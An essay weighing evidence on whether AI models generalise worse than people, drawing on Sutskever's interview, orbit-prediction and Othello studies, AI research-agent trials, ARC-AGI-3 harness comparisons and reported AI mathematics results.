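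*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes the more radical experiment of training multi-trillion-parameter models for relatively few steps on a small, varied collection of text, with settings that make memorising difficult. Its author suspects that such a model would do badly for most of its training and then begin to generalise as people do. Kim and colleagues' results partly support this, since strong weight decay let larger models keep improving on the same text. But the improvement was already levelling off at 1.4 billion parameters, and they saw no sudden change like the one the proposal predicts.

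## Do today's models generalise worse than people?

A company that can afford to train on trillions of words may not care how many its model needed, as long as the model handles whatever people ask of it. Sutskever thinks it often won't, and in his November 2025 interview with Patel he called it obvious that people generalise better than models. He supported this with examples rather than measurements.

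### The over-practised student

He had been puzzling over why models do so well on difficult tests but have had so little effect on the economy. For instance, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it does so but adds a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first bug, and it can keep switching between the two. A person who could pass the same programming tests would be unlikely to get stuck like this.

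Sutskever suspects that the tests are part of the reason. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning needs people to choose the tasks, and a team that wants good scores at release may take ideas for those tasks from the tests without quite meaning to.

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel expect the 100-hour student to have the better career. He says models are like the 10,000-hour student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations on them.

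The comparison explains how a model can score highly and still make silly mistakes, but it is partly circular. The 100-hour student did well because of a talent Sutskever calls "it", so we would expect that student to do better later anyway. To find out whether heavy practice narrows a learner, we would need to compare the same student after 100 hours and after 10,000.

### Few examples and unfamiliar cases

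Sutskever thinks people beat models on both sample efficiency and performance on unfamiliar cases, which the tennis examples separated. He says a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes.

He expected the reply that evolution gave people a head start, and he accepts it for sight and movement. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Since people also learn these quickly and reliably, he concludes that they probably have a better general way of learning than today's models. This inference is reasonable but not secure, because algebra may draw on much older abilities, such as language and planning.

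Sutskever suggests that part of the answer is that people can tell how well they are doing before anyone gives them feedback. A teenager driving a car, for example, notices at once that it is drifting. In temporal-difference learning, a value function does the same job by keeping a running estimate of reward. But Sutskever also said that anything a learner can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. If so, a value function would help with sample efficiency but leave the deeper problem unsolved.

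Performance on unfamiliar cases is hard to test, because companies keep their training data secret and the data cover a large part of everything people have written. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the training data happened to contain 60 of them or close variants. A model that gets all of those right and a quarter of the rest scores

$$60 + 0.25 \times 40 = 70.$$

A person who gets 60 of 100 questions right without having seen any of them generalises far better than a model that scores higher because it saw many of them in training. Nobody outside the company can tell which questions the model had seen. Its mistakes aren't clear evidence of poor generalisation either because, as Sutskever pointed out, its pretraining data may happen to have covered that subject thinly.

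Researchers can get round the secrecy about training data by training their own model on data they have made, or by asking a commercial model questions whose answers nobody has published.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

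Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits. The force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the distance between them, $r$:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

If the network had learned something like this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict forces. The researchers gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples and got a different wrong formula each time. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance from the sun.

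The examples contained enough information. When the researchers gave the planets' true masses, positions and speeds to a very simple method, the search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

The researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained a model on game records and then had it reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The model had apparently kept little beyond what it needed to predict the next move. Even so, training on game records helped with new questions. A network learning to tell which colour had more pieces on the board got 95.6% right if it had already trained on game records and 75.4% if it hadn't.

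The failure to find gravity may be partly due to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had learned only roughly which bins were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to learn the law of gravity.

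Liu and colleagues instead trained new networks on plain numbers, adding some noise so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. These networks predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, a network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

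Newton's law explains why two positions are enough. If $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $GM$ the strength of the sun's pull, then

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - GM\frac{\vec{r}_t}{\lvert\vec{r}_t\rvert^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its current speed, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. A network that is given only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to compute how the path bends.

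This reply shows that such networks can represent a force. But Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew Newton's law. Networks that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who wanted good predictions would have chosen one that fits an ellipse. The researchers also only detected the force in the network's internal activity. They didn't repeat Vafa's test of whether a network uses what it has learned on a new task, and their suggestion that a Newtonian network would predict very unfamiliar orbits well is speculation.

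The two studies are strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying rule, and the experiments with generated videos of rolling balls found the same. They are weaker evidence that models do worse than people, because neither study tested people. It also took people 78 years to get from Johannes Kepler's description of elliptical orbits in 1609 to Newton's publication of the law behind them. The networks were also small and trained only on orbits, while Sutskever was talking about models trained on most of the internet.

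### Good engineers, poor researchers

For those larger models, the best test uses questions that nobody has answered in public. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results as if for a conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to tell when tabular data differs too much from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors and web access.

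The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix only one fault, in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck in errors. But the graders gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

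The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned them after small tests, often on examples they had made up. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

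Criticism didn't help much either. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human graders did later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and handed in papers over the page limit.

This is close to what we would expect from Sutskever's comparison of the students. Developers can give a model endless practice at writing code because they can automatically check whether it runs, but they can't automatically check whether an experiment was worth doing. Rerunning one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't peculiar to one company's model.

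But there were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. No human researcher was given the same six days for comparison. Most people couldn't write an acceptable conference paper in any amount of time, so the agents fell short of experts rather than of people in general. The models used are no longer the strongest, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

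### Learning inside a prompt

On the other side of the question, chatbots can learn a new notation from a single example. If you write "red cup, left shelf" as `cup.r@L` and ask a chatbot to write "blue plate, right shelf" the same way, it will answer `plate.b@R`. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could already use a made-up word in a sensible sentence after reading its definition.

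As with the programming manual, the model's parameters don't change, and the model no longer has the notation when the conversation ends. Sutskever's complaint about data therefore applies to training, and much less to what a trained model does with the text in its context.

A single example always fits more than one rule. The "r" in `cup.r@L` could stand for "red" or for the cup's last owner, Rachel. The model guesses as we would because it has learned how people usually abbreviate things. It would probably find an unnatural rule harder to learn, as a person would.

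Levine gave Patel an example of combining skills. The International Phonetic Alphabet appears mostly in dictionaries, where it shows how to pronounce single words. A language model can still write a recipe in it when asked, though it has probably never seen one. This is real generalisation to a new combination, but a fairly easy kind, because the model can compose an ordinary recipe and convert it one word at a time, and dictionaries contain nearly all the words. An agent designing a study can't similarly break the job into pieces it has already seen.

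Vafa and colleagues also tested learning within a prompt, and found it much less impressive. They told three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) that a planet was circling a sun, and listed its position at 450 moments. For ten of those moments they also gave the gravitational force, without saying what the numbers represented, and asked the models to fill in the rest.

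Within one solar system the masses stay the same, so $F \times r^2$ is constant. In the example that the researchers print, the planet is at $(-26.06, -7.01)$ when the number is $2.908 \times 10^{-5}$. There $r^2$ is about 728.3, which makes the constant 0.0212. At the last position on the list $r^2$ is 656.5, so the missing number should be

$$\frac{0.0212}{656.5} \approx 3.23 \times 10^{-5}.$$

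All three models must have been trained on many statements of Newton's law, yet most of their predictions were poor. They had learned the law but didn't recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and many people who learned the law at school would make the same mistake. Still, the test is a better example of what Sutskever describes than the orbit network is, because these models already had the knowledge they needed.

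### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the coloured-grid puzzles, tests learning on the spot more thoroughly. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, had about 500 members of the public try the games, and people can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of its paper. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

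Headlines reported a higher figure for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and pass back its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

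| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 99.9% can't be compared directly with the earlier scores, because those came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between that 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better memory. With both models on the Standard harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Memory also has a large effect on scores. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our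 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled Sol's scores.

For a comparison with people, though, the Provider Adapter may be the fairer harness. People playing a game can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, while the Standard harness makes the model rely on notes instead. ARC Prize nevertheless holds that a truly general AI should be able to manage with notes.

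The number of moves is most relevant to sample efficiency, since each move is a piece of experience. ARC Prize compared Astra with the median number of moves among the people who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. The result is a very large change from the experiment with the disguised video game, where the learning program from 2017 needed over a thousand times as many key presses as people did.

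The human figure may understate how well people can do. ARC Prize paid participants for their time, with a $5 bonus for each game they finished, so they may have had little reason to save moves. Astra used little experience, but its runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

As it learned each game, Astra developed a shorthand in its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and used it to record the rules and plan several moves ahead. The chatbot in the shelf example copied a notation from the user, whereas Astra made up its own for a situation it had just worked out. This is evidence against the claim that current models can't form a usable picture of something unfamiliar.

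ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is generally intelligent. The games always respond to a move in the same way and have definite goals, unlike most situations at work. A model that masters them could still do badly at choosing which experiment to run.

### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics almost completely avoid the worry about secret training data, since a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. Take any network of points joined by lines, in which no single line is the only link between two parts. The conjecture is that we can always choose loops in the network so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. The outlines of a cube's six faces do this for the cube, but the difficulty was to prove it for every such network.

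OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra has helped to solve other long-standing problems and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions from Epoch AI. In October 2026, OpenAI "dumped solutions to hundreds of math problems", as thezvi put it in *AI #190*. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, covers 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that the Lean program can check, and OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain errors.

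If even a modest share of these results hold up, it is no longer plausible that models only repeat what they have read. A new proof may well combine known techniques, as most proofs by people do. To say how reliable the models are, we would need to know how many problems they tried and how many times they tried each one.

These results don't refute Sutskever's claim about data. In November 2025, Patel already assumed that models were better than the average person at mathematics, and asked whether they were better at learning it. A model trained on nearly every published theorem and millions of automatically marked problems may still have learned far less from each one than a student would.

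OpenAI credits the cycle double cover proof to GPT-5.6 Sol. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the research questions with the same model, it failed in the usual ways. Both tasks were new to the model, so unfamiliarity can't explain why it succeeded at one and failed at the other. A conjecture is an exact statement of what has to be proved, and each step in the argument either follows or doesn't. For the research question, the agent had to decide what evidence would be good enough, and it judged this badly.

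### Better learners or more lessons?

A rising score may mean that models handle unfamiliar tasks better, or that fewer tasks are unfamiliar. Let $c$ be the share of a test that resembles something in the training data, $F$ the success rate on those familiar tasks and $U$ the success rate on the rest. The score is

$$S = cF + (1 - c)U.$$

Suppose $F$ is 85%, $U$ is 25% and $c$ is a quarter, so the model scores 40%. A company could raise this to 70% by collecting enough new data to bring $c$ to three quarters, without making the model better at unfamiliar tasks. Or it could keep the same data and find a training method that raises $U$ to 65%, which also gives 70%. Anyone who sees only the two scores can't tell which has happened.

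Patel thinks recent progress has come mostly from data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he says it isn't clear that companies have made much progress on sample efficiency in recent years, while they have greatly widened the range of what they train on, partly by paying large numbers of experts. He also argues that if training tricks were responsible for most of the progress, rivals would find it harder to catch up, because they can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers but can't see its training tricks. Epoch AI found that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

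The argument is suggestive, but rivals can also catch up because researchers change jobs and publish papers, or because two teams have the same idea. A model trained on a leading model's answers may also gain abilities that came from the leading model's better training method, so fast copying doesn't show that the original progress came from data.

The two explanations also overlap, because wider training can make a model better at unfamiliar tasks. The video model that learned mazes from few examples was trained on a broad range of footage that included no mazes of that kind. Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Companies had six months to study the games that ARC Prize publishes, and they could have built thousands of similar ones for practice. That would be teaching to the test, but because each game has its own rules, a model would mostly learn how to explore. People value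 this skill, though practice on small, predictable games may not prepare a model for an office or a kitchen.

For a business, the distinction matters mainly for tasks that are too unusual for anyone to collect examples of. Patel thinks the share of people's work that is like that varies by occupation. He expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than now, even though models have improved fastest at software.

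Results since October show the same mixture of high scores and complaints that Sutskever described a year earlier. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that users were pointing out its failures. We can compare that score with the earlier 62.7% only if it came from the Standard harness. In *AI #197*, thezvi found the new model more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using mainly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression, and a model can be less useful for reasons unrelated to generalisation, such as its manner or caution.

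With the score at 100%, ARC-AGI-3 can't measure further progress. The first score on a new test, before any developer has had time to practise for it, would be a better guide to generalisation. On ARC-AGI-3, that first score was 0.50% in March 2026, on games that people could solve. The next chance to make this measurement will be the release of ARC Prize's next test, which is still being planned.
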